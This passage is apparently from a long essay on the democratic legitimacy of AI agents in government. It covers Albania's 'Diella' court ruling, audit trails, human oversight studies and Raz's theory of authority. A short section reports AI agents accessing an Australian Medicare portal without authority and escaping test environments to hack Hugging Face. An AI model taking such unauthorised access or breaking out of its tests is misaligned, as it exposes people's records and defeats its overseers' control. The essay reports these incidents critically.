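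A presidential decree of 12 September appointed Rama as prime minister, and a second decree of 15 September appointed his cabinet. Both made Rama responsible for setting up and operating the virtual minister. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages giving him this responsibility, arguing that the president had created a new ministerial structure with no basis in the constitution or in law.

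The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that the majority did not rule on the merits, because the passages applied only to Rama and laid down no general rule it could review, and because the members lacked standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers. The majority also found that the decrees had not made Diella a member of the cabinet. In the court's view, Diella is a platform that helps process tender data and has no legal personality or capacity to act independently.

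The majority nonetheless added, as a general point about AI in government, that public powers come from the constitution and the law, and that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace them. It said responsibility stays with the body or official that holds the power. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court also wants a clear and foreseeable legal framework, particularly where AI may affect people's rights, and a way to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data. One judge agreed with the result but thought the court should have stopped once it found that the passages contained no general rule. Two others dissented, arguing that a minister must be a human being who carries political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as one was more than a matter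 of image.

The decrees remain in force, but on the court's reading they gave Diella no power, so officials are legally responsible for tenders. In practice, though, officials who always accept the system's ranking of bidders would be letting it decide. The dissenters' worry about the title also seems justified, because a bidder who hears that a "minister" rejected her offer may not realise that she should blame an official.

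Rama said that Diella could not favour relatives because it had no cousins, according to Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht*, but the people who run the system might favour theirs. It belongs to AKSHI, the state's information agency, which reports directly to the prime minister. In December 2025, prosecutors placed AKSHI's director and her deputy under house arrest, accusing them of steering contracts to companies close to them. The charges concern the agency's own contracts, not any decision by Diella. But a government that wants to take power over tenders away from officials it doesn't trust also has to ask who will control the software.

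Anila Bisha, the actress who lent Diella her image and voice, has sued the government. According to Tirana Times, she claims that her contract covered only a digital assistant on a public services website. Her complaint is about private consent, but it rests on the same argument as the constitutional one, that permission for an assistant doesn't extend to a minister.

### Whether existing institutions are enough

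Johannes Himmelreich, in *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), opposes calls for the public to take part much more directly in decisions about AI. He thinks AI creates no new demand for justification in systems that were already coercive, so more participation would largely duplicate what existing institutions do. He also argues that it would take time and money, which poorer people are least able to spare, and that it might distract from the injustices that led people to call for it. He would rather make administration itself more democratic.

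Stone and Mittelstadt reject his premise about justification, but they would also use existing legislatures and regulators. They add that those bodies must make a decision about the system before anyone can call it authorised.

Robodebt supports Himmelreich's position, because Australian legislation already made averaging unlawful without a citizens' assembly on algorithms, and a government that followed its own lawyers' advice would not have used it. COMPAS, however, supports Stone and Mittelstadt, because a contested choice about fairness took effect without any of the existing institutions making it. A city that wants to use a housing agent could satisfy both sides by having its council debate and vote on the agent's purpose, which errors are acceptable and which questions the agent must leave to officials.

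That wouldn't satisfy everyone who favours wider participation. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, argue that eight sceptical arguments are misconceptions and can be resisted. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, go further, claiming that everyone affected by AI has a right to help govern it through measures such as local AI councils and public audits. They admit that participation can be a sham when organisers invite people without giving them any power. Consulting people about the housing agent after the council had signed the contract would probably be an example.

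### An audit trail back to the public

People can rely on a chain of authorisation only if someone can show it to them, even when every step in it is valid. Lazar wants an audit trail that shows, on demand, which agent made a decision and who authorised it, "all the way back to the sovereign authority of we the people".

Lazar gives online copyright as an example of decisions that can't be traced back to proper authorisation. Governments protect platforms from liability for pirated material if the platforms remove it promptly. The platforms built algorithms to do this, and they remove too much because removing too little could cost them more. Lazar concludes that the platforms are rewriting copyright law without authorisation. Someone who traced the removal of a lawful video back through the algorithm would find a statute about piracy, but nothing that allowed the company to take down lawful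 videos.

For the claimant whose payment stopped, the trail would start with the log of what the agent did. It would then need to include:

- the instructions and the version of the model that the agent was using
- the contract that says what the developer may change without asking the city
- the council's decision to use the agent, with any limits it set
- the law that gives the city power over housing benefit, and the clause under which it counted the transfers as income

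The last item is the most likely to be missing. If the agent decided by itself that the sister's transfers were income, the trail would end at a general power to assess income. An official would have to decide whether the law supports counting the transfers as income. If it doesn't, contracts and council minutes can't authorise the decision, even if they are complete.

Records that only insiders can read also have limited value. The Robodebt departments had the crucial legal advice in their files for years, while the people receiving debt notices knew nothing about it. The Royal Commission recommended that the government make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent experts to examine.

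The trail should end with people, because at present only they can answer for what it shows. Lazar says in his lecture that a person's relation with a bot can so far be reduced to a relation with those who design or deploy it, though he thinks generative AI may change this. In IFFS's *Are public decisions made by artificial intelligence democratically okay?*, the political scientist Eva Erman likewise insists on a human somewhere in the chain whom others can hold accountable. She finds it very hard to see how AI could legislate legitimately, and suggests a sliding scale from legislation through policy to administrative decisions. On that scale, the housing agent moves towards legislation whenever it settles what counts as income.

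### When the effects cross a border

So far this section has assumed that the city's public should authorise the agent. But suppose the claimant's sister lives abroad and sends the claimant money. When the agent counts that money as income, she may have to send more, and she has no vote in the city. The developer may be in a third country and sell the same agent to 40 cities.

The all-affected principle says that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin pointed out that the simplest form of this principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who the voters are. The sister is affected if the city counts family transfers and unaffected if it doesn't, so nobody can know before the vote whether she should have one. Goodin therefore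 defended a version that includes everyone whom any possible decision might affect. He accepted that this would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

Many critics treat that result as a refutation. Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that being affected by a decision doesn't always give people a say in it. If four men propose to the same woman, her choice affects all of them deeply, but they don't get to vote on it. David Miller argued in *Democracy's Domain* (2009) that voters need some mutual trust and shared understanding to govern themselves well, which a worldwide electorate for housing benefit would lack. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that people should have power in proportion to their stake. That would give the sister more say than a distant stranger, but it abandons the equal influence that Kolodny and Viehoff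 base their case on.

The all-subjected principle gives a say only to those whom a body's rules bind, which fits the city's claimants much better. The sister has no duty to obey the city, so she has no claim to vote there, however much its decisions affect her. But the principle may not keep electorates as small as its supporters hope. Arash Abizadeh argued in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) that a state coerces foreigners by closing its border to them, and so owes them a say in its border policy. On his view, a foreigner refused a visa by a ministry's agent belongs to the public that must authorise the agent. Goodin himself later observed that states often claim to bind people outside their territory, for instance with laws against counterfeiting their currency.

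When a foreign developer's AI agent screens tenants for most of a city's landlords, the all-subjected principle seems to give the tenants no say over it, because the developer makes no law and formally binds nobody. Yet the agent's choices may do more than the city council's to determine where they live. The tenants' own legislature can give them a say by regulating the agent, since the principle entitles them to a say in a legislature they are subject to. Voters in the developer's home country can restrict the company, but they can't authorise it to decide for tenants abroad, because they have no such right themselves.

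This suggests that the public that must live under an agent should decide whether to authorise it, and that outsiders should have something less than a vote. The city could invite people who send money from abroad to object to the rule on transfers, and let the sister correct a record about her. International assemblies are another possibility. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes democratic processes that companies, governments and multilateral bodies would commission, some of them global. Such an assembly could tell a developer what people in many countries object to. But if the developer chose the question and could ignore the answer, the assembly would only have advised the developer and would not have authorised anything.

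### Agents that nobody authorised

An AI agent can also act on people without any chain of authorisation. In 2026 an agent opened files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, although no Australian law or official had given it the right to. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests and hacked Hugging Face in July also had no authority to do so.

Such cases differ from Robodebt, in which a government stretched a power it had. A company that runs an agent can authorise it to use the company's own computers and data. It has no authority over a public health portal, so it cannot give the agent any, and approving the agent's conduct afterwards would not change that. Being let in by a system does not give the agent authority either, just as a working password did not give the retired caseworker authority.

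Whoever runs the agent still owes the people concerned an account of what it did. Those whose files the agent may have opened need to know soon enough to guard against misuse. The government needs to know because it is responsible for the portal and has to decide whether to close it, investigate or prosecute. Telling them promptly doesn't make the access rightful, but delay makes matters worse because it leaves a private company as the only one able to decide what to do about a breach of public records.

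## Decisions in which no human operator takes part

A city with every law and contract in place still has to decide how much its officials will do in each case. Its four main options differ in what a claimant knows and whom the claimant turns to.

| Arrangement | What an official does | What the claimant can find out | Whom she can turn to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Reads the file and decides, with a recommendation from the agent | The caseworker's reasons, and whether they match the recommendation | The caseworker, who has studied the case |
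| Approval | Signs or rejects each decision the agent drafts | Who signed, and the reasons in the draft | The official who signed, if she read enough to answer |
| Sampling | Checks some of the agent's decisions afterwards | The rules, the agent's log and the error rate in the sample | The team that runs the checks, which has probably never seen her case |
| Rules only | Sets the agent's instructions and limits | The rules and the agent's log | The officials who wrote the rules, or an appeal body |

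Only advice and approval involve a human operator.

An approver may know much less about a case than a caseworker does. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool analyses the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim. The referee signs the ruling if she agrees; otherwise she revises it and the department investigates the discrepancy. At five minutes each, she could sign 96 rulings in an eight-hour day, compared with the two or three she could write at three hours each. Disagreeing also takes more effort than agreeing and draws attention to her.

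Sampling catches common mistakes well but often misses rare ones. Suppose officials check 200 of the agent's 10,000 decisions at random, and the agent has misread the 20 files that contain handwritten letters. The sample has only about a 1 in 3 chance of including any of those files.

An AI system's advice can also shape a case before the caseworker opens it. *Artificial intelligence in the exercise of public authority and the democratic accountability* (2026), a study of Polish and European law, covers these less visible uses, in which AI classifies cases or drafts the statement of reasons. It argues that people need an explanation of the system's part in their case, and that accountability requires more than a record of the decision.

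An agent can make some decisions in a case with human approval and others without it. An official might approve the letter that stops a claimant's payment, although nobody approved the agent's earlier choice to request only three months of bank records. If a loan from the claimant's sister appears in the fourth month, the official won't see it, and the decision will look sound.

### A decision as an act of mind

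One argument for human involvement is that there is no decision unless somebody has made up their mind. Judges of the Federal Court of Australia disagreed about this in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer typed some details into a computer template, which produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and describing this sum as including interest. The officer didn't read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later denied that it had decided to waive the interest, and in 2016 it waived only a very small part.

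All three appeal judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt. Two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, nevertheless ruled against Pintarich:

1. Making a decision generally involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and expressing it in an overt act.
2. The only officer considering the request had reached no conclusion about the interest.
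3. So nobody had decided to waive it, even though the letter said that the payment included interest.

AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) presents a mental process and an outward act as requirements of any valid decision. The judges were more cautious, calling this a general statement of what a decision involves and accepting that it might not apply to every issue.

Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that the statement described how officials usually decide, but thought it might soon be "an artefact of the past", because departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. He pointed out that a court order is a decision even if it fails to express what the judge intended. If an authority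 could disown a letter by saying that its officer had been thinking something else, nobody could rely on its letters. The majority accepted that its ruling might seem unfair but thought such cases unlikely to arise often. Kerr doubted that they would be rare, because automated and human decisions had come to depend so much on each other.

The majority's first premise could help or harm the housing claimant. If no official considered her case, perhaps the city never decided to stop her payment and still owes her the money. But she might also have no decision to appeal, or find that a letter promising her arrears doesn't bind the city. Kerr's test protects her better, because she can read the letter but can't know what anyone at the office was thinking.

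Legislation can also remove the requirement that a decision involve a mental act. Kerr cited an Australian statute on business names under which a computer program's decision counts as the agency's own. A similar law would make the city answerable for what its agent does. But such a law wouldn't mean that anyone had thought about the claimant, so people who believe she is owed a person's attention need a moral argument for that belief.

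### Decisions in the public's name

Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel, two legal scholars in Israel, offer such an argument, which grew out of their opposition to private prisons. In *The Case Against Privatization* (2012), they argued that a private person can follow the state's orders without carrying them out on the state's behalf. Punishment is meant to express the public's condemnation of a crime. A company's guard can lock the cell door as instructed, but in their view the condemnation then doesn't come from the state.

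Their 2024 book *Reclaiming the Public* develops this into a theory of public decisions. Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, sets out its two requirements. Officials' decisions must defer to the public's own perspective, and they must be attributable to the public, so that citizens can be held responsible for them. In a chapter called *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), Dorfman and Harel apply the theory to algorithms. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

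1. The value of some decisions depends on who makes them and how, as well as on whether they are good.
2. People are the authors of such decisions only if someone makes them in the public's name.
3. A decision made in the public's name must be open to discussion and debate, which requires transparency, challengeability and what they call "particitability".
4. AI algorithms often fail to meet these conditions, for reasons that are structural rather than temporary.
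5. So extensive use of AI in public institutions distances people from decisions and undermines their authorship of them.

Volokh rejects the theory as an argument against privatisation. Two of his objections, though not about AI, also apply to it. He accuses some critics of private prisons of comparing an ideal public sector with a greedy private one. In 2009 Israel's Supreme Court struck down a law allowing private prisons because the companies' motives were economic. It held that imprisonment by such companies violated human rights even if inmates were treated the same as in public prisons. Volokh replies that public employees may also care only about their pay. Likewise, a tired caseworker with 400 files may never ask what the public would think of counting family loans as income. Dorfman and Harel can answer that her role requires her to ask, so she can be criticised for not asking.

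Volokh also suggests that whenever critics point to a past failure, they should imagine a clever advocate of privatisation drafting better contract terms. A clever advocate of AI could answer the fourth premise in a similar way, by proposing that a city publish the agent's rules, hold a hearing on them each year, and let any claimant dispute how the agent applied them. If algorithms only *often* fail the three conditions, the city might design one that meets them. To show that the failure is structural, Dorfman and Harel need to identify a requirement that better design couldn't meet.

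One candidate is the ability to take up the public's standpoint. An engineer might try to supply it by training the agent to predict what citizens would think about family loans. A prediction could give the city's officials a reason to review the rule, but it wouldn't settle what the public's standpoint is. Revel and Pénigaud's warning against treating AI summaries of public opinion as binding applies to these predictions too.

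Frost (2024), in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that decisions get their public character from the way administrators work together. Administrators discuss cases, criticise each other, draw on unwritten practical knowledge and deal with elected representatives. She thinks this helps them track the public's varied view of its own interests, and that machine learning would impoverish that public character even if engineers solved the problems of bias and opacity.

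If Frost is right, keeping one human in each case is not enough. A referee who signs 96 drafts a day has little time to talk to colleagues. But a city that used its agent for routine claims and had a team of caseworkers discuss the difficult ones might preserve more of this shared practice than an overworked office without AI. So Frost's claim that machine learning inevitably impoverishes public decisions seems too strong, at least for partial automation.

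### Institutions that hide behind a machine

A human might also be needed because someone has to answer for the decision. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, treat responsibility as a relation between people in which those responsible must be able to explain their reasons and intentions to others. They argue that automation lets an institution avoid explaining itself, and they call this agency laundering, by analogy with money laundering.

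In their example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject without facing the anger of those who teach it. He appoints a committee whose members he knows will abolish it, and then tells the teachers that it was the committee's decision. A city could use a housing agent in the same way if it wanted to cut spending without saying so. It would meet all five of their conditions for laundering:

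1. The city is morally responsible for housing benefit.
2. It gives the agent a causal role in deciding who receives it.
3. It describes the agent as neutral and reliable.
4. This obscures the city's own part in the results.
5. As a result, the city fails to account properly for stopping people's payments.

Rubel and colleagues find all five in Houston, where the school district used a statistical system called EVAAS to identify ineffective teachers and dismiss them. The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of students' progress. But most of the studies that the American Statistical Association reviewed in 2014 found that teachers have only a marginal effect on test scores, so even a reliable measure of progress may be a poor measure of a teacher. Those who lost their jobs were told that they were ineffective, which may well have been false, and the district's own choice to dismiss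 people on this evidence was less visible.

By contrast, Rubel and colleagues think the Wisconsin Supreme Court avoided laundering in *Loomis*, a case about COMPAS scores in sentencing. The court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. That made the trial judge clearly responsible. Rubel and colleagues concede that a judge might still make up reasons to fit the score.

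Their account doesn't imply that an official should approve every case. They argue that putting a human in the loop can itself disguise who is responsible, if she has too little time or training to decide well. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the person takes the blame for a failure of the larger system much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The Nevada referee could end up in this position, because her signature would be on every mistaken ruling.

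An organization can also sometimes avoid laundering without a human operator. In a variation on the university example, the head appoints a committee because he sincerely believes in democratic government, even though he can guess what it will decide. He has to account only for appointing it. Rubel and colleagues extend this to an agency that adopts an algorithm to make arbitrary assessments more consistent and openly acknowledges the algorithm's biases. The agency has to account for its choice to deploy the algorithm, which it hasn't hidden. The housing claimant would still need the reason for the decision in her own case, but an official who can investigate her complaint and answer for the result could give it without having approved the decision beforehand.

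An institution might reply that a learning system is so unpredictable that nobody is responsible for what it does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether such gaps exist but point out that claiming one is itself a way to launder responsibility. If the city knew the agent was unpredictable, it has to explain why it let the agent stop payments.

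### The right to rule and the capacity for self-government

Arthur Applbaum's *Legitimacy* (2019) suggests a more radical argument. He thinks a government can rule free people legitimately only if its decisions reflect its reasons and its actions reflect its decisions. A ruler who fails this test is "wanton", a word he takes from Harry Frankfurt, who used it for creatures that act on their desires without caring which desires move them. Applbaum mainly has incoherent and impulsive governments in mind. To apply his view to machines, one has to add a premise about them:

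1. Only an agent that can govern itself by reasons can hold a right to rule others.
2. An AI agent cannot govern itself by reasons.
3. So an AI agent cannot hold a right to rule.

The second premise is open to dispute. An AI agent can make a plan, notice that it conflicts with an instruction and revise it, which looks like governing itself by reasons. But the hint experiments showed that the reasons a model states are often not the ones that led to its answer, and a planner that never evaluates whether its goal is worth pursuing may still be a wanton in Frankfurt's sense. People also rationalise and often follow goals they haven't examined. Anyone defending the second premise therefore has to name a capacity that ordinary officials have and AI agents lack. Caring whether a decision is right may be one, but nobody knows how to test a machine for it.

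Even if the argument is sound, the city can accept its conclusion and say that the right to stop payments belongs to the city, with the agent only its instrument, like a calculator. Applbaum's test then applies to the city. Suppose the agent treats family transfers as loans in March and as income in June, and no official has noticed or could explain why. The city's actions then no longer reflect any decision it has made, so it is governing wantonly through the agent. The city could correct this by checking the agent for consistency, without having an official approve every case.

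### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

In 2020, Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined the possible justifications for a right to a human decision. Cary Coglianese, in *A Right to a Better Decision* in The Regulatory Review, calls this the most significant and systematic analysis of those justifications. Huq argues that many complaints about machine learning also apply to people, and he doubts "whether a transparency gap exists" between the two. He would rather give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which roughly means one whose predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events happen.

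Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* claims that humans can respond to new arguments and take account of context in ways that a mechanical process can't. But it also claims that adding human review to even a simple algorithmic tool tends to produce more mistakes. Research gives this claim qualified support. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses occurred mainly when the AI was better, while the combination tended to outperform both when people were better.

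Woods argues in *Robophobia* that people routinely prefer worse-performing humans to better-performing machines, on the roads and in courts, hospitals and armies, and that this bias is harmful. If the housing agent wrongly stopped 100 payments a year and caseworkers wrongly stopped 300, a right to have a caseworker decide could leave 200 more families a year without rent money.

Huq and Woods make a strong case against preferring human decisions on the grounds that they are more accurate or easier to understand. Their case is weaker against Dorfman and Harel, who hold that it matters who decides even when the results are equally good. Calibration also addresses only part of the claimant's complaint, because a risk score can be calibrated across 10,000 households and still rely, in her case, on a fact that no housing rule mentions.

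### The officials who wrote the rules

A further objection to all these arguments is that a human has already taken part. Officials decided that nobody with more than 1,900 euros a month would receive the benefit, so when the agent stops a payment for that reason, it carries out their decision. Similarly, in *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English Court of Appeal treated a car park company as making its offer by presenting its ticket machine as ready for use, although no employee dealt with the driver.

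This view works well for fixed rules, because the officials considered the reason and can defend or change it. The claimant doesn't need a person to work out that 2,100 is above the limit of 1,900. A caseworker would have to apply the same limit, so using software instead removes little judgement from her case, though it may remove a chance to notice an error in the figures.

Tracing a decision to the programmer works less well when an AI agent chooses its own steps. The Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* concerned a trading program that had sold one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market price. In 2020 the Court of Appeal looked to the programmer's state of mind to determine what the program's owner knew about the mistake, because the program was deterministic and did only what the programmer had written. The trial judge had observed that the law might need to develop for a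 computer that "could be said to have a mind of its own".

The officials who deploy an AI housing agent are still responsible for what it does, but they can't have decided that loans between sisters count as income if none of them considered the question. When a caseworker settles such a question, the city can say that it appointed her to use her judgement. It can say the same about the agent only if the law allows the city to delegate judgement to software, as well as calculations.

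A practical test is whether the officials, shown a decision before it took effect, could name the rule it followed from. They could for a claimant with 2,100 euros in wages. They would have to think about the sister's transfers, which suggests that they hadn't yet decided how to treat them. Referring such cases to a caseworker would largely preserve the officials' claim to authorship, but the agent would have to recognise them. An agent that confidently treats a loan as income gives no sign that the case was difficult.

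### Whether human operators do what is expected of them

A human operator has to do more than agree with the system if she is to think about a case, speak for the public or answer for the result. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies expect. It also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, but Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* notes that the law offers no guidance on how to judge the quality of the human review.

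Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands in 2023 that tested for automation bias, an undue readiness to follow a computer's advice, and selective adherence, a greater readiness to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants made decisions about teachers' employment after seeing a prediction from an algorithm or a human expert.

| Participants | More adherence to the algorithm than to the expert? | More adherence when advice fitted a stereotype? |
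|---|---|---|
| 605 | No | Not tested |
| 904 | No | Yes, for both kinds of advice |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

The researchers suggest that the civil servants were alert to discrimination because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had become public shortly before. If so, their vigilance might fade. The results count against the idea that people defer to computers in particular. They don't show that the participants checked the advice well, since people can also defer too much to a human expert.

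Human oversight didn't prevent discrimination in a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. About 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some were advised by a system that discriminated and others by one programmed to be fair, and both groups were equally likely to follow the advice. In *Democratic legitimacy of AI in judicial decision-making*, Vidaki and Papakonstantinou propose that courts combine AI assistance with human oversight, partly to protect judges' independent reasoning. The Joint Research Centre's results suggest that a court would also need a way to check whether its judges were still reasoning independently.

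These experiments tested advice about one decision at a time. Approving an agent's actions is harder in some ways, because a plan may be wrong even if each step looks reasonable. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju gave 248 people an AI agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. The researchers varied whether people helped plan the task, carry it out, both or neither. Having people help carry out the task was useful when the plan was good, but plans that only seemed plausible easily misled people about how far to trust the agent.

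Extra work can make reviewers less careful too. Beck and colleagues, in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong engaged less with the task and accepted more of the AI's mistakes. Nevada's plan likewise requires a referee who disagrees with the ruling to revise it.

Evidence from ordinary use comes mostly from programmers. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The company's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced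 users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems.

Programmers may be sensible to let an agent work and interrupt it only when needed, since they can often undo a bad change and they notice when their own software breaks. A benefits official who approves a wrong decision doesn't lose her own home, and she may never hear what happened to the family affected. She also can't interrupt an agent halfway through a case if she sees only the finished letter.

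Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to prove that its form of oversight works and then submit its case for public approval. A city could test its approvers by adding 50 wrong drafts to a month's work, including some that count loans as income. It would stop any that the approvers missed before they reached a claimant. If the approvers caught 45, the city would have some grounds to say that an official had considered each case. If they caught ten, the city could give them fewer cases and more time, or admit that the agent was making the decisions and tell claimants which official was responsible for those decisions.

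## Whether better decisions can make up for missing knowledge and assent

Suppose the city has its caseworkers and its AI agent decide the same 10,000 housing-benefit cases, and an independent panel finds that the caseworkers got 800 wrong and the agent 300. Keeping the caseworkers would mean 500 more wrong decisions. A family that kept its home because the agent was more accurate might not mind that nobody can follow the agent's reasoning or that nobody asked claimants to agree to its use, and some philosophers think the family would be right.

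### Raz's test

The best-known argument of this kind is Joseph Raz's reply to Robert Paul Wolff. Wolff held that people have a duty to judge for themselves what is right, and that they fail in this duty whenever they obey an authority. Raz thought that obeying an authority can be the best way for people to do what they already have reason to do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) quotes Joseph Raz's normal justification thesis from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Under this thesis, the normal way to establish one person's authority over another is to show that the second person "is likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" by accepting the first person's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Raz adds that directives should be based on reasons that already apply to the people they address,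 and that people should let a directive replace those reasons instead of weighing it alongside them. An official who follows an AI agent only when she already agrees with it gains nothing from its accuracy.

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), also sets an independence condition, which limits authority to matters where it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself without an authority's help. A matchmaker with an excellent record has no authority over whom people marry, because choosing one's own partner matters more than having the best one.

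Raz's thesis is about directives, but the agent stops the claimant's payment without telling her to do anything. The agent most obviously directs the officials. They have reason to pay everyone who qualifies and nobody else, and they would do this better by following the agent. The independence condition also holds, since getting claims right matters more than letting officials decide them for themselves. So on Raz's account the officials should normally follow the agent.

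The claimant also has relevant reasons, such as a reason not to keep money she isn't entitled to. But Raz accepts that authority varies from person to person. In his example, an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. Similarly, a claimant who knows that her sister's transfers were loans knows more about them than the agent does, so she has no reason to defer to the agent about them.

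The independence condition may also protect some decisions by the public. Perhaps a community should decide for itself whether help from relatives counts as income, even if an agent would write a better rule. If so, the agent's accuracy might give it authority to apply the rule but not to write it.

In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003), Richard Arneson argues that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power, and that democracy is legitimate when it leads to better results than the feasible alternatives. On this view, being unelected doesn't in itself put an AI agent at a disadvantage. But the results include everything that follows from an arrangement over time, such as how easily a later government could abuse it. The city would also have to compare the agent with every feasible alternative, not only its present caseworkers.

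### When 300 errors can be worse than 800

The totals don't show who bears the errors. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 claimants have irregular wages, and that the agent makes errors only in their cases.

| Claimants | Cases | Caseworkers' errors | Agent's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady wages | 9,000 | 720 | 0 |
| Irregular wages | 1,000 | 80 | 300 |
| All | 10,000 | 800 | 300 |

A cleaner whose hours change every week now faces a 30% chance of a wrong decision, compared with 8% before. On Raz's account, officials have no reason to follow the agent in her case, though they still have reason to in the other 9,000 cases. Arneson's view also counts against using the agent for everyone, because there would be only 80 errors if the agent decided the claims of people with steady wages and caseworkers decided the rest.

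This solution depends on someone noticing the pattern. It also doesn't settle which group's record should count for a particular claimant. She may have irregular wages, which the agent handles badly, but also an employer that reports them every week, which it might handle well. "Likely" in Raz's thesis has no definite meaning until someone chooses which group to use.

The same error can also recur across institutions. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by an algorithm usually becomes a moral problem only when many institutions use the same algorithm, or algorithms trained on the same data, because one person may then lose a wide range of opportunities for no good reason.

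Suppose each of the 10,000 claimants applies at three offices over several years. If caseworkers in each office err in 8% of cases, independently of one another, they make 2,400 errors in total, but only about five people get a wrong decision every time (0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0005). If all three offices instead use an agent that gets the same 300 people wrong, there are only 900 errors, but nearly 60 times as many people get a wrong decision every time. Real caseworkers' errors aren't fully independent, since an unclear rule can mislead all of them, so the true difference would be smaller.

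Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to such decisions so that different institutions don't all exclude the same people. This makes sense for employers or landlords choosing among many suitable applicants, but it would be a strange way to treat a benefit claimant, who either qualifies or doesn't. A better remedy for her is to have a person or a different system decide when she reapplies.

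An instrumentalist can accept all of this, because being shut out everywhere is a bad result and should be counted as one. But someone who compares the agent with the caseworkers one office at a time will miss that result.

### What a claimant would need to check the record

The argument from accuracy works only if the agent really is more accurate. The city could count successful appeals, but this would miss people who never realised that the decision was wrong or were too ill to challenge it. To check the claim, a claimant or someone acting for her would need:

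- a count of errors in a random sample, made by people who neither built nor bought the agent
- the caseworkers' errors on the same cases
- separate figures for payments wrongly stopped and payments wrongly continued
- error rates for groups that the agent might treat differently, such as people with irregular wages
- the version of the agent that the figures describe, since an update could change them

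A sample of 500 cases would be enough to tell a 3% error rate from an 8% one. If the panel found 15 errors, the true rate would probably be between 2% and 5%. But a group that makes up 1% of claimants would contribute only about five cases, so the panel would have to examine more of that group's files.

The claimant could have all this information and still not know why her own payment stopped. Raz's account doesn't require her to know why, but it does require that people be able to know whether an authority is legitimate, because those who can't tell good authorities from bad ones won't reliably follow the good ones. His account therefore needs knowledge more than assent, and the knowledge it needs is of the decision-maker's record rather than its reasons.

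### Chomanski's voters and his queen

Expecting even that much knowledge may be unrealistic. In *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, Chomanski (2022) imagines a city that opens a public consultation to everyone but holds it somewhere people can reach only by helicopter. He thinks a government does something similar if it calls an algorithm comprehensible because anyone could, in principle, learn to understand it.

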